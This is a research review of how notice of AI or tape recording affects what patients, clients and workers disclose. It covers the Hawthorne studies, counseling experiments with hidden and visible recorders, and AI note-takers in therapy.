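# How Notice of AI Presence Changes What People Reveal and How They Behave

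## Notice, observer effects and how candor is measured

Clinics, employers, researchers and websites increasingly tell people that an AI is recording, transcribing, interviewing, assessing or monitoring them. Notice means telling people that an AI is present and what it does. People given notice may speak or act differently from those not given it, and researchers have looked for this difference in settings as varied as psychotherapy, hiring and laboratory games played for money.

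*Does Being Recorded Change the Conversation?*, an article from the medical university UTHealth Houston, gives the example of a doctor asking a patient whether he is taking his medication. The article is about AI scribes, software that records a clinical visit and drafts the note. The patient might answer, "I've missed a few doses," or he might explain that he stopped three months ago, when he lost his job and could no longer pay for it. Both answers may be true, but only the longer one tells the doctor that the problem is money. The example illustrates how a patient can agree to the recording, trust the doctor, understand the software and still give the short answer. It doesn't measure how often notice leads patients to give the short answer instead of the longer one.

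Notice can affect whether people agree to take part, how openly they answer, or both. If those who refuse differ from those who agree, the recordings represent only the people who agreed, a bias known as consent selection. Among those who take part, notice may change their candor, which is how fully and truthfully they answer, including on sensitive matters. They may withhold, which means leaving out or softening something they would otherwise have said, for example by giving a short answer. Self-disclosure is what people reveal about themselves, and researchers measure it by amount, depth or sensitivity.

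Notice may also change self-presentation, in which people adjust what they show to fit the standards they think their audience holds. The audience is whoever the speaker believes will hear, read or judge the words, now or later. A patient could admit to every missed dose and still dwell on how hard he had tried. Notice may also change what people do, as well as what they say. A change in behavior caused by knowing that one is observed is called an observer effect, reactivity or the Hawthorne effect, and its fading as people get used to the observation is called habituation. A chilling effect is a narrower effect in which people refrain from lawful speech or conduct because they fear that someone is watching or will punish them.

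Withholding is rarely visible, but video sometimes captures it. Karlsen, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Video recording as a data collection method in vulnerable populations*, describe a hospital visit by a patient with advanced cancer. When the physician stepped out, the patient and his wife began to talk quietly. Then she looked toward the camera and made a hush signal, and they stopped talking.

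### The Hawthorne studies and what became of them

The observer effect is also called the Hawthorne effect, after the Hawthorne plant, a telephone equipment factory near Chicago. From 1924 to 1927, engineers there varied the lighting for women who assembled relays and wound coils. In 1927, researchers moved five relay assemblers into a separate test room and spent five years changing their rest breaks, hours and pay. According to the textbook version, output rose with every change, even when the lights were dimmed or the breaks removed, because the workers knew they were getting attention. The psychologist John French coined the term "Hawthorne effect" in 1953.

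The factory's own records do not support the Hawthorne effect. Franke and Kaul (1978), in *The Hawthorne Experiments*, ran the first statistical analysis of the test-room data and attributed most of the variation in output to management's replacement of two of the five women, the Depression, and the quality of raw materials. They interpreted the replacements as discipline, which others have disputed. But Jones (1992), in *Was There a Hawthorne Effect?*, compared each woman's output before, during and after the experimental changes and also found "slender or no evidence" of the effect.

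The lighting data, which most scholars thought lost, turned up in archives in Milwaukee and Boston. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, noticed that the engineers always changed the lights on a Monday. Output jumped on those Mondays, but it jumped just as much on Mondays when nobody touched the lights, since Saturday output was always very low. Output was also higher while experiments were under way, but only by 3 to 4 percent, and the difference disappeared once the two economists allowed for changes over time within each room.

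Observer effects may exist even though the original Hawthorne story is weak. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) covers 19 studies designed to measure them, nearly all in health research, and 12 found a statistically significant effect. The pooled odds ratio was 1.17. An odds ratio compares the odds of a behavior in two groups, and 1 means no difference. If half of people would do something unobserved, a ratio of 1.17 implies that about 54 percent do it when they know they are being studied. In the randomized trials alone the ratio was 1.06, too close to 1 to rule out no effect. The reviewers doubted that there is a single Hawthorne effect and thought the size depends on the task and setting.

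The measured size of the Hawthorne effect also depends on the quality of the research. In *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022) pooled 15 later studies and got an odds ratio of 1.79 from the weaker ones and 1.04 from the sounder ones. They argue that the label covers several biases. People who agree to join a study differ from those who decline, they try to keep to what they signed, they conform to what they think the researchers want, and being measured draws their attention to the behavior.

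Observer effects can be large when people know exactly what the observer is counting. In *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026) fitted a German intensive care unit with sanitizer dispensers that logged every use. On ten mornings, a student openly recorded who cleaned their hands. Between seven and eight o'clock on those mornings, the dispensers logged 2.56 uses per patient per hour, compared with 1.37 on mornings without the student. The rate returned to its old level as soon as the student left. The amount of sanitizer per use hardly changed, which fits the idea that staff adjusted the behavior they believed the student was checking.

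### What a notice bundles together

A student with a checklist is a simple kind of observer, but "An AI is recording this visit" is notice of several things at once: a device in the room, a lasting record, human readers the speaker may never meet, and possibly a machine that forms a judgment.

The device by itself seems to have the least effect. *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research* (Herath, Kulas and colleagues, 2026) pooled surveys of people whom researchers had filmed. About 48 percent had noticed the camera, 19 percent had concerns about it and 15 percent said they had changed their behavior, though results varied widely between studies. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* provides a more direct comparison, from an intensive care unit in São Paulo. Staff cleaned their hands on 56 to 65 percent of the occasions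 that called for it when a human observer was present, and on 40 percent when only an electronic counter was running. The counter ran day and night while the human came for sessions, so the hours are not strictly comparable, but a gap of that size suggests the staff responded more to the observer than to the device.

A record matters because it remains after the conversation ends. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, surveyed 4,510 American adults online in 2015. The study did not involve AI. In a sample of all adult ages, 22.5 percent had at some time avoided telling a clinician that they were not taking a medicine as instructed, compared with 17.6 percent among people aged fifty and over. About a third of respondents who had withheld information on this or any of six other subjects said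 they had not wanted it in their medical record.

A record may have many readers. *Who Is in the Room?* (De Masi, Manzano and colleagues, 2026) describes AI recording in pediatric emergency rooms, where clinicians face a "dual audience" of the family in front of them and an institutional observer behind the camera. One recording may be used for documentation, staff debriefing, training, quality review and developing new algorithms, and consent to one use does not extend to the others. A speaker who is told only that they are being recorded has to guess which audience to worry about.

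AI systems also differ in whether they judge people. An AI scribe drafts a note that a clinician then reviews, whereas a hiring system may score the applicant. People do not always know which kind they are dealing with, and an AI is harder to size up than a human observer. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* points out that a therapist can introduce a trainee or supervisor by name and let the patient decide how far to trust them, whereas the software is imperceptible while it works.

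An experiment that compares "an AI is recording" with no notice tests several things at once. If people hold back, the result cannot show whether they feared the AI, the transcript or an insurance company that might later read it. To separate these, the researcher has to change one and hold the others constant, for instance by telling everyone they are being recorded and varying only who will hear the recording.

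### An AI added to a conversation and an AI that replaces the listener

Sometimes the AI joins a conversation between two people and adds a listener. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, interviewed 17 family doctors near Toronto and concluded that an AI scribe turns a two-party consultation into a three-party one, in which doctors say some things partly for the software. In other cases the AI replaces one of the people, for example by asking the interview questions, assessing the application or playing the other side of a game.

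The survey by Levy and colleagues gives reason to expect that AI scribes and AI interviewers push candor in opposite directions. The most common reason for withholding something was not wanting to be judged or lectured, which respondents chose for 82 percent of the things they had kept back in the all-ages sample and 64 percent in the older one. Not wanting the matter on record was much less common, at 35 and 31 percent. An AI scribe adds a fuller record while the doctor who might lecture stays in the room. An AI interviewer removes the doctor, though it may keep the record. People could therefore reveal more to a machine than to a human, provided they believe no human is reading what they say. That condition is often hard to meet, because many systems that replace the human listener pass the transcript to a human afterwards.

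### How researchers measure candor

The cheapest method is to describe a situation and ask people what they would do in it. Researchers can easily collect these stated intentions from thousands of people and change one sentence of the description at a time. Cox and Fritz (2022), in *What is in the toolkit (and what are the tools)?*, a guide to research on doctor–patient talk, point out that these imagined consultations leave out the long relationship between a real doctor and patient. People who only imagine a scribe in the room also have no real secret to hide, such as a lapsed prescription.

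Questionnaires and interviews conducted afterwards at least concern an event that took place, but they rely on people to notice that they changed, remember it and admit it. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have been less than candid about their own lack of candor, which would make the true rates higher, and that the reasons people gave may be explanations they arrived at later. Self-reports can also overstate change. Herath and colleagues found only two studies that reported both how many people noticed the camera and how many of those then changed. In the study that relied on self-report, 80 percent of those who noticed said they had changed. In the study that used objective measures, 9.8 percent changed. The studies involved different people in different situations, so the gap proves little by itself, but it is a good reason to check whether a finding rests on observed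 or self-reported change.

Coded transcripts measure what people say more directly. Coders split a conversation into units and label each one, typically by speaker, topic, and whether it was a question or a statement. For self-disclosure, they usually look at breadth, the range of subjects, and depth, how personal the speaker gets. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) takes both measures from social penetration theory, which holds that breadth and depth grow as trust builds. *A Robot That Listens* (2025) scores information, thoughts and feelings separately, which is sensible because a person can talk for longer without saying anything more intimate.

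Transcripts have two limits as a measure of candor. They do not show what the speaker left out, so "I've missed a few doses" looks like a complete answer until someone checks whether the patient has been filling his prescriptions. They also require a recording, so researchers have nothing to code for a group that was not recorded. Recording everyone and telling only some of them would fix this but raises ethical problems.

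Economists prefer to measure incentivized behavior, in which a choice costs or earns the participant real money. A participant who claims to be generous has to give money away. But the sums are usually small and the partners are strangers, so these choices are weak evidence of what people would tell a therapist about a relapse.

Observer effects seem to fade with time, which complicates all of these measures. Herath and colleagues found six studies in which people became more comfortable, or reacted less, the longer they spent on camera, though all six relied on self-reports. Karlsen and colleagues mention a team that made five videos of each patient and never used the first, to let the strangeness of being filmed wear off. A single-session experiment therefore probably measures an observer effect near its peak.

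### Random assignment and the effect size d

Comparing people who accepted an AI with people who refused it is a poor test of notice, because the two groups may have differed from the start. Random assignment lets chance decide who gets the notice. With enough people, the groups will be alike on average in health, shyness, views on technology and everything else, so a difference in their answers can be attributed to the notice. Berkhout and colleagues found 1.79 in weaker studies and 1.04 in sounder ones, which gives some idea of how much a poor design can inflate an observer effect. But if random assignment takes place after people have agreed to join, the results don't cover those who would have declined.

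To compare experiments that use different scales, researchers often report an effect size called d. It is the difference between the two group means divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their mean:

d = (mean of group A − mean of group B) / standard deviation

Suppose 100 patients fill in a health questionnaire. Fifty of them, picked at random, first read a notice that an AI will analyze their answers. They admit an average of 5 sensitive problems and the other fifty admit an average of 6, with a standard deviation of 2 in each group. The effect size is then d = (6 − 5) / 2 = 0.5, which is medium by a common convention that counts 0.2 as small and 0.8 as large. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 69 percent of the patients without notice admit more than the average patient who read the notice. With a standard deviation of 5, the same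 gap of one problem would give a d of only 0.2.

With fifty patients in each group, the estimate is also rough, and the data would be compatible with a true d anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Because d is based on averages, it doesn't show how many patients withheld information. Eight patients who each conceal six problems lower their group's mean as much as forty-eight who each conceal one, and a doctor would want to know which had happened.

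## Counseling experiments that compared recorded and unrecorded talk

Therapists recorded sessions long before software could write notes from them. In the early 1930s, Earl Zinn used a dictaphone to record a patient's psychoanalysis at Worcester State Hospital in Massachusetts. Gottschalk and Auerbach's handbook *Methods of Research in Psychotherapy* (1966) has five chapters on how patients and therapists react to recording. In the foreword, the psychiatrist Henry Brosin called the camera or tape recorder a "third element" in a confidential relationship, and Huang and colleagues described the AI scribe in much the same way sixty years later. Because a tape recorder doesn't draft notes or judge anyone, experiments with tape recorders mostly test only one part of an AI note-taker's effect, that of a lasting record that other people may later hear.

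Unrecorded talk leaves nothing to score, so some researchers secretly recorded people, while others told clients the truth about whether they were being recorded and relied largely on questionnaires. Parks (1984) reviewed four decades of this work in his psychology master's thesis, *The Effect of Audio Tape Recording of TAT Stories*, and added an experiment. He concluded that the research was "full of contradictions."

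### Recorders hidden from the client

Secret recording began as a check on counselors. According to Parks, Covner (1944) disguised a microphone as a gooseneck lamp and compared the recordings with the counselors' own reports of their interviews. The reports contained less than a third of the talk, and 10 to 25 percent of that content was inaccurate. The clients did not know about the microphone. The counselors knew that Covner was recording some interviews, and some knew which ones, but this made almost no difference to how complete or accurate their reports were.

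Harper and Hudson (1952) told every marriage counseling client that they would record only the first part of the interview, but they secretly recorded the rest too. Four judges compared segments from the two parts and "were unable to detect any negative effects of the recorder." Because the study compared two parts of each client's own interview, differences in shyness or talkativeness between clients could not bias the result.

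Van Atta objected in 1969 that the recorded part had contaminated the supposedly unrecorded one. A husband who has given a flattering account of a quarrel on tape may well stick to it once he thinks the recorder is off. If the recorder made clients careful throughout, the judges would find no difference between the two parts. The recorded part also always came first, so clients who warmed up over the hour would have seemed more guarded in that part. This would have biased the results against the recorder, but the judges still saw no harm from it. Warming up is therefore an unlikely explanation for their result, while contamination remains a good one.

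Roberts and Renzaglia (1965) used one of three recording arrangements in each session. The tape recorder was in plain view, only the microphone was visible, or the whole system was hidden and neither client nor counselor knew about it. They counted self-references, remarks in which clients speak well or badly of themselves. According to Parks, clients made the most positive self-references with the recorder in view, fewer with only the microphone in view, and the fewest with the hidden system. Negative self-references did not differ significantly.

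Brown, Moller and Ramsey-Wade (2013), in *Recording therapy sessions*, describe the same experiment differently. They agree about the positive remarks but write that clients made more unfavorable ones when they did not know about the recording. The two accounts are compatible if Brown and colleagues mean the share of unfavorable remarks, but this is a guess. For example, a client might make ten unfavorable remarks and five favorable ones when she thinks nobody is recording, and ten of each when she knows somebody is. The number of unfavorable remarks is the same, but their share drops from two thirds to a half, so a therapist listening to the second session would get a more favorable impression of her.

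The experiment is the best evidence from these decades that a recorder encourages self-presentation, but it is not strong evidence. Brown and colleagues report eight participants. The counselors also knew about the recording in two of the three arrangements, and a counselor who expects a supervisor to listen may be warmer and draw out more favorable remarks. Clients knew about the recording in both open arrangements, so if the difference between those two holds up, seeing the machine had an effect beyond knowing that it was running.

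### Clients who knew about the recorder

Tanney and Gelso (1972) told half of their clients that they would record the sessions for supervision and told the other half that they would not, and they used no hidden recorders. Half of the clients had come about personal problems and half about their education or career. Parks reports that recording did not significantly affect any of the study's four outcomes, and that the kind of problem did not change this.

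A year later Gelso got a different result. He told one group of clients that he would make an audio recording of their sessions, a second that he would record audio and video, and a comparison group that he would record a few minutes near the end. Afterwards the clients filled in a questionnaire about how far the session had stimulated or inhibited them, and the three groups' answers did not differ significantly. But clients in the comparison group were rated significantly higher on self-exploration than clients in either of the fully recorded groups.

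The effect of recording depended on the client's problem. Gelso concluded that recording inhibited self-exploration in clients with educational or vocational concerns, although it did not make them less satisfied with the counseling. Among clients with personal problems, those recorded on video were less satisfied than the others. It seems odd that recording would restrain people talking about their careers more than people talking about their private lives. A client who answered Brown and colleagues' survey decades later suggested a possible reason, writing that when you are "under pressure with problems, I didn't really take any notice." Students choosing a course of study may be less preoccupied and so notice the recorder more.

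Gelso's comparison group also expected to be taped for part of the session. If that made them somewhat careful, the gap between recorded and wholly unrecorded clients would be larger than the one he measured. He found that the effect did not shrink in the second interview. But two interviews are a short trial, and in *The experience of adolescents participating in a randomised clinical trial*, 29 young people said they had got used to the tape recorder over the course of therapy.

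In their other 1972 study, Gelso and Tanney examined which clients feel inhibited by recording. Clients completed the Adjective Check List, a personality test, then had an hour of recorded counseling and rated how far the recording had kept them from expressing personal feelings or problems. Clients who scored higher on self-control, endurance, order, deference and self-abasement felt more inhibited. Those who scored higher on autonomy, exhibition and lability (changeableness) felt less inhibited. Gelso and Tanney described the most inhibited clients as "orderly, dependable and responsible, but at the expense of individuality and spontaneity."

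Every client in that study was recorded, so it can only rank clients by how inhibited they said they were, not show that any of them said less than they would have without the recorder. Parks later summarizes it as showing that clients with educational or vocational concerns reported inhibition and clients with personal problems did not, but the results he gives do not support this. Personality scores predicted inhibition in the first group and not in the second, which could happen even if both groups felt equally inhibited on average.

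The pattern still matters for interpreting consent rates, because deferential people probably find it hard to refuse a counselor's request to record. If the clients most likely to agree are also the most likely to feel inhibited, a high consent rate is poor evidence that recording does no harm. No study in Parks's review tested this.

### Predicted and reported inhibition

In his own 1969 study, Van Atta gave 88 clients of a college counseling center a questionnaire after a session, asking them to predict how different kinds of observation would affect them: a tape recorder, a psychologist behind a mirror, a psychologist in the room, a film camera with sound, and a television camera. He concluded that clients expected each of these to dampen an otherwise stimulating experience.

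People may be bad at predicting how being observed will affect them. Ford (2008), in *The Effects of Two-way Mirrors, Video Cameras, and Observation Teams*, interviewed one group of participants in a clinic training room with a mirror, video equipment and an observation team, and another group in a room where covers hid the equipment. The groups did not differ in how they rated their relationship with the interviewer or in how much their attention turned to themselves. Ford then asked the first group what the equipment had been like and the second group what it would have been like. The second group predicted a much larger effect than the first reported.

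Ford's result suggests that Van Atta's clients overestimated their own inhibition. They might still have been somewhat inhibited, because people who did face the equipment may have changed without noticing. In Gelso's 1973 experiment, recording had no effect on clients' questionnaire answers but did affect ratings of their self-exploration. So people may overestimate their inhibition beforehand and underestimate it afterwards. The camera research that Herath and colleagues reviewed conflicts with the idea that people underestimate it afterwards, so self-reports can evidently be wrong in either direction.

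### Uneasy therapists

Nearly all of these experiments used college students or counseling center clients. Lamb and Mahl (1956), in *Manifest Reactions of Patients and Interviewers to the Use of Sound Recording*, studied 35 psychiatric patients, most of them applying for outpatient treatment. An interviewer drew each patient's attention to the running recorder in a standard way. Sixty percent showed no visible sign of disturbance, and another 20 percent showed none after the opening moments. All but two gave productive interviews.

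Five of the 34 patients who allowed the recording were openly hostile to it. Independent observers also rated all five above the median for general hostility during the interview, leaving out anything they said about the recorder. Some of the objections may therefore have come from people who were already angry. However, Lamb and Mahl counted only overt reactions and had no unrecorded group. A patient who said he didn't mind the recorder and then didn't mention his drinking would have been counted as undisturbed.

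Lamb and Mahl also sent a questionnaire to members of the Yale psychiatry department and analyzed the answers of 40 therapists who had recorded their work. More than half reported little or no disturbance while recording. Another 35 percent said recording made them self-conscious about technique and more careful in every interview, and 7.5 percent were disturbed enough to pay less attention to the patient. About half thought they conducted therapy differently with the recorder on, and three quarters of those believed the difference influenced the therapy's effects.

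Fifty-five percent of the therapists thought that knowing about the recorder affected patients in intake interviews, 20 percent thought it didn't, and the rest gave no opinion. Therapists who were more disturbed by recording were also more likely to say that it affected patients. Lamb and Mahl suggested that many of these therapists may be projecting some of their own unease onto their patients.

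Lamb and Mahl's evidence for projection is a correlation that has at least one other plausible explanation. The therapists who were more disturbed by recording were also the ones who said they worked differently while recording. A stiff, cautious therapist may well make a patient stiff and cautious, and would then be right about the patient's behavior and mistaken only about its cause. Separating these explanations would require comparing each therapist's opinion with what that therapist's own patients did, which Lamb and Mahl do not report.

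Brown and colleagues cite several later writers on training who take up the projection idea and say resistance to recording comes from therapists who fear scrutiny of their work. Whether recording impairs therapists is disputed. Ford cites older research in which cameras made trainees anxious and less effective, but also a 2002 experiment by Ellis and colleagues in which video recording neither raised trainees' anxiety nor lowered their performance.

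### Storytelling tests and a tester with a pen

Several researchers moved the question from counseling to psychological testing, where it is easier to control what people talk about. In the Thematic Apperception Test (TAT), a tester shows a person a series of pictures, and the person makes up a story about each one. Clinicians interpret the stories as evidence of the person's feelings and preoccupations.

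West (1953), in an unpublished thesis that Parks reviews, ran the best-controlled of the secret-recording experiments. Fifty-nine psychology students told stories in two sessions. Both were recorded, but each student knew about the recorder in only one. West varied whether the open or the secret session came first and which pictures went with each. Students whose secret session came first had no earlier recording to be wary of, so Van Atta's objection to Harper and Hudson does not apply to that half of the data.

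Knowing about the recorder made no significant difference to the length of students' stories, the time they took to respond, the number of prompts they needed or pictures they rejected, or the significance of what they told. However, students used more words in their second session than in their first. Because word count was sensitive enough to show this effect of practice, it is more credible that the recorder had little effect on length.

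Sauer and Marcuse (1957) found that anxious students talked more when they could see a recorder. From a pool of more than 1,600 new students, they picked seven with high anxiety and seven with low anxiety, and tested each student once with the microphone and recorder in full view and once with both hidden. The anxious students began sooner, spoke faster and used more words when the equipment was visible. The calmer students showed the same tendency, but the differences were not significant. The extra words do not necessarily mean that the anxious students were more candid, since nervous people sometimes hurry to fill a silence.

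Parks noticed that nobody had compared recording with the alternative, in which testers wrote down every word by hand. Marcuse had reported in 1957 that about 15 percent of roughly 60 students felt uncomfortable being recorded. Parks suspected that at least as many would have been uncomfortable with a tester writing down everything they said.

Parks's own experiment used thirty psychology students. Each told five stories in a room where the tester ran a tape recorder in full view and five in a room where the tester wrote the stories down verbatim. Half of the students started in the room with the recorder. He asked everyone beforehand whether they objected to the recorder, and no one did.

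The students spoke at an average of 78 words per minute to the recorder and 35 to the tester who wrote by hand. Parks interpreted the faster speech as more spontaneous, but much of the gap probably reflects how slowly people write. One student complained of having to stop "to let interviewer catch up," and another said that the writing broke their train of thought. Total words, number of adjectives and time taken did not differ significantly between the two methods. As in West's experiment, students told longer stories in the second session, whichever method they used.

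Parks also asked the students whether either method had distracted them more, and their answers split about as evenly as chance would predict. Those who disliked the recorder gave reasons that would be familiar to users of AI note-takers. One was self-conscious about their voice. Another could think only of the long silence on the tape. A third missed the small signals a listener gives: "A tape recorder says nothing - making me nervous." A fourth pointed out that a tape can be played repeatedly, a worry about the later audience rather than the machine in the room.

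Parks's comparison matters because few clinicians who give up a recorder keep no record at all. They write or type in front of the client, or reconstruct the session afterwards. Researchers who compare recording with no record may therefore attribute to the recorder an effect that any visible documentation would have. The same problem arises with AI scribes wherever the clinician would otherwise be typing.

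*Learning from tinnitus patients' narratives*, a case study of therapy for people with ringing in the ears, reports that Freud advised against taking notes in session because the gain in precision did not make up for the poorer attention. The therapist in the case study also decided against taping sessions, because suffering patients might see the recording as a project that competed with their care, and instead wrote notes from memory after each session. Covner's counselors omitted more than two thirds of the talk from their reports, which shows how much this method can miss.

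### Why the results conflict

Reviewers disagree about this literature. Parks saw contradictions, while Brown and colleagues write that the older studies they cite all concluded that recording could harm the client, the therapist or their relationship. That is too strong, at least for Lamb and Mahl, most of whose patients showed no sign of minding being recorded.

Some of the conflict comes from differences in what the studies measured. Sauer and Marcuse counted words, Roberts and Renzaglia counted remarks about the self, Gelso used ratings of self-exploration, and Van Atta asked about expectations. A recorder could raise a client's scores on the first two measures and lower the third. Someone performing for an unseen listener might talk faster, say more good things about himself and examine his troubles less. This is a conjecture, since no single experiment measured all of these in the same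 people, but it would reconcile the positive findings.

Ford draws on a theory that gives the conjecture some support. The psychologists Duval and Wicklund proposed in 1972 that people see themselves as objects for others to look at when they face a mirror, hear their own taped voice or are with another person. People then compare themselves with whatever standard the situation brings to mind, and if they fall short, they feel bad and try to escape the reminder or close the gap. A client who wants to seem capable would close it by describing himself more favorably.

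If the standard that comes to mind is honesty, the same process should make people more candid. Ford cites research in which people facing a mirror gave more honest answers about threatening matters, and psychiatric patients reported their past hospitalizations more accurately. On this theory, the direction of the effect depends on what the person thinks the occasion calls for. The students in Parks's experiment heard at the start that they were taking a test of imagination, "one form of intelligence," which invited them to perform. Ford's own results are a difficulty for the theory, because the mirror and cameras did not increase participants' attention to themselves. She suggests that they may have distracted themselves from the equipment.

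The studies were also small. A study that compares fifteen recorded clients with fifteen unrecorded ones has a four-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference only if the true effect is very large, with d a little over 1. Designs like West's, which test the same person twice, can detect smaller effects. But a finding of "no significant difference" among a handful of people cannot rule out an effect big enough to matter to a therapist.

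Most participants were students, and many had little to hide. Parks doubted that clients in need of clinical help would react as his students did. The one study of psychiatric patients had no comparison group. In the other studies, the "no recording" groups varied widely. Harper and Hudson's clients had just finished a recorded conversation, Gelso's expected a few minutes of tape, and Parks's students watched someone write. By contrast, Tanney and Gelso told half of their clients that nobody would record them, and Roberts and Renzaglia's clients with the hidden system heard nothing about recording.

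Researchers also seldom considered who would hear the recordings. In Parks's review, only Tanney and Gelso told clients why they were being recorded, and they found no effect. That could be because clients find a supervisor reassuring as a listener, or because the measures missed an effect. No study recorded every client and varied only who would listen.

### What secret recording cost

Secret recording let researchers score the talk of people who believed that nobody was recording them. The alternatives were scientifically weaker. Keeping some recording in the comparison group, as Gelso did, blurred the comparison. Researchers could also ask clients how they had felt, but Gelso's questionnaire did not detect a difference that appeared in the ratings.

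These experiments put clients who had come for help at the most risk. Harper and Hudson lied to clients about whether they were being recorded, and some may have talked about their marriages more freely because of the lie. Roberts and Renzaglia told neither the client nor the counselor about the recording in their hidden condition, so the counselor could not object on the client's behalf. The students in the West and the Sauer and Marcuse experiments risked less because they were inventing stories about pictures, but the researchers still made the choice about recording for them.

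Brown and colleagues consider covert recording ethically indefensible now that participants must give informed consent, and they think this may partly explain why so little research followed. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy advises that patients should understand they may withdraw consent at any time without penalty. Covert recording rules this out because clients don't know they are being recorded. In 2016, Briggie, Hilsenroth and colleagues still wrote of "surprisingly little exploration" of how patients react to recording, in *Patient Comfort With Audio or Video Recording of Their Psychotherapy Sessions*.

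*Being right vs. getting it right*, a 2023 linguistic study, examines moments in recorded therapy when participants refer to the recording. These moments show when someone is thinking about the recorder, but not what they chose to leave out because of it.

Covner's treatment of his counselors suggests a milder form of concealment. Some knew he would record a portion of their interviews but not which ones. A researcher could ask clients for the same permission in advance and then compare the sessions they believed were recorded with the others. But a client who has agreed to recording at unannounced times may be a little careful in every session, in which case no session would be free of the recorder's influence.

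## Therapy clients living with recorders and AI note-takers

Most early experiments with tape recorders lasted one or two sessions, but clients of trainee therapists may be recorded for months. In 2011, Britain's national program for talking therapies told its trainees to tape every session and submit three recordings of each patient for examination, according to Brown and colleagues. These clients have time to get used to the recorder, and their accounts are the main evidence that people in therapy do get used to it.

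Briggie and colleagues asked 390 new clients at a university-based outpatient clinic about audio and video recording. Seventy-one percent were willing to consider it, and 52 percent had slight concerns or none. People who scored higher on paranoia or on interpersonal sensitivity, a tendency to feel inferior and uneasy around others, were less comfortable with it. Comfort also varied with the clinician who did the intake, so it may depend partly on how the clinician asks.

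Clients who disliked the idea of being recorded were no more likely to refuse treatment than the rest, and they stayed about as long and improved about as much. Briggie and colleagues took this as support for recording in training, research and practice, and it does suggest that asking clients for permission to record does little harm. But they measured comfort before therapy began, and a client who dislikes the recorder can attend every session and improve while avoiding one subject throughout.

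The 71 percent figure leaves more than a quarter of clients unwilling. In 1969, Van Atta likewise found that over a quarter of clients would reject counseling if they had to accept recording. Yet the therapists Brown and colleagues surveyed said clients rarely refused, which surprised several of them. People may have become more comfortable with technology since 1969. Some probably also find it harder to refuse a therapist in person than on a form, and a few of the therapists suspected that clients agreed out of obligation.

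### What clients mean when they say they forgot

Clients who accept recording say they adjust quickly. Twenty-three patients in long-term psychodynamic therapy or psychoanalysis let researchers tape five consecutive sessions, and reported afterwards that they had adjusted within two. Their therapists gave much the same estimate, although they had overestimated how disruptive patients would find the research interviews. The therapists' apparent accuracy about the taping counts a little against Lamb and Mahl's suggestion that therapists project their own unease about recording onto patients.

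The researchers approached 36 patients, and 13 declined. The researchers called the experience of those 13 irrelevant, because informed consent exists to let such people decline. That is ethically reasonable, but it does not help anyone who wants to know how recording affects clients in general.

All five clients who answered Brown and colleagues said they soon forgot about the recorder. Thirty clients had been invited by their own therapists, so the five who replied were probably among the most obliging. They also had some odd ideas about what the recordings were for. One thought that if a client returned, the therapist would go back to the old tapes to check whether the problem had come up before. Clients can evidently stop noticing a recorder while being mistaken about who will listen to the recording and when.

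A client can also forget the recorder and still not speak freely. She might decide in the first session what she will not say in front of it and never think about that decision again. She would truthfully report that she forgot the recorder, but she would leave those things out for the whole therapy. Questionnaires that ask how long people took to adjust cannot distinguish her from a client who holds nothing back.

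Some therapists did notice an effect. One said that clients sometimes seemed to say things for whoever might listen to the tape, "as if there is another audience to this confidential space." The same therapist described a dictaphone that beeped and stopped working, and compared it to a silent person suddenly interrupting. People who have grown used to a recorder in this way can become aware of it again, since one beep made everyone notice it.

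### When the recorder comes back into the conversation

*Being right vs. getting it right* reports a search of 472 recorded sessions from four German-language psychodynamic therapies, which found 23 moments when the therapist or the patient referred to the recording. At most one session in twenty contained such a moment, which fits the clients' claim that they forget the recording. The researchers counted a reference as helpful if the patient went on to explore her own experience and as disruptive if she did not. Two of the passages they print come from the same patient, a woman with depression, and are more than a hundred sessions apart.

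The helpful passage comes from her first session, when her therapist wondered whether he was keeping her from speaking freely. She said the difficulty was in her, and imagined talking to only a tape recorder. He pointed out that there was already one in the room. She explained that she meant a tape recorder without him, to which she would have to say everything. After some long pauses, she said that perhaps she had trouble with this because she was afraid of what was there, and of things she had repressed coming out.

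The therapist's remark about the recorder led the client to name a fear that had little to do with recording. Even when she imagined the therapist gone, she expected difficulty because she would have to hear herself, which complicates the idea that people will open up once no human is listening.

In the 109th session, the client and her therapist disagreed about something he had said earlier. She had heard him say that she was not warm-hearted. He thought he had said only that warmth and sexual desire did not come together in her relationship. He suggested watching the video of the previous session, and after nearly four seconds she replied, "no i do not want to see this at all." He explained that his memory differed from hers and described what she must have thought. She did not take up the point.

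She had presumably grown used to the recorder by then, but that doesn't prepare a client for a proposal to play the recording back to settle an argument, which is what disturbed the session. Another patient did the same thing to his therapist. He pointed to the camera and told the therapist to watch the scene again, and a few weeks later he offered to rewind it on the spot. The researchers judged the effect disruptive in all three printed passages where someone appealed to the recording as evidence of who had said what.

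The search covered only what people said about the recorder, so it would have missed the wife in the hospital video who hushed her husband without speaking. In the other 449 or more sessions, nobody mentioned the recorder, but without unrecorded sessions for comparison, it is unclear whether the recorder affected what people said.

### Software that writes the note

AI note-takers have brought recording from training clinics into everyday therapy. McCrudden, Swirbul and colleagues (2026) describe one such tool at Talkspace, the online therapy company where they work, in *AI-Powered Documentation for Mental Health Providers*. Over about a year, more than 1,500 therapists used it to draft over 286,000 notes, and both therapist and client had to consent. About a fifth of the notes came from therapy by written message, which leaves a record with or without AI. *When the Chart Is Watching Back*,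 an article from the American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy (AAMFT), reports that mental health was among the fields with the highest use of an AI scribe at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system.

NPR's *Therapists are using AI to take notes* describes Molly Quinn, a 31-year-old librarian in Arkansas who had been seeing her therapist for two years when the therapist mentioned trying an AI tool for notes. Quinn asked for time to research the tool because she wanted to know whether her words would stay on the device or go to the cloud. Halfway through that day's session, she noticed that her therapist wasn't writing as usual and had propped up an iPad, and she realized that it was recording. She froze for a moment and then kept talking.

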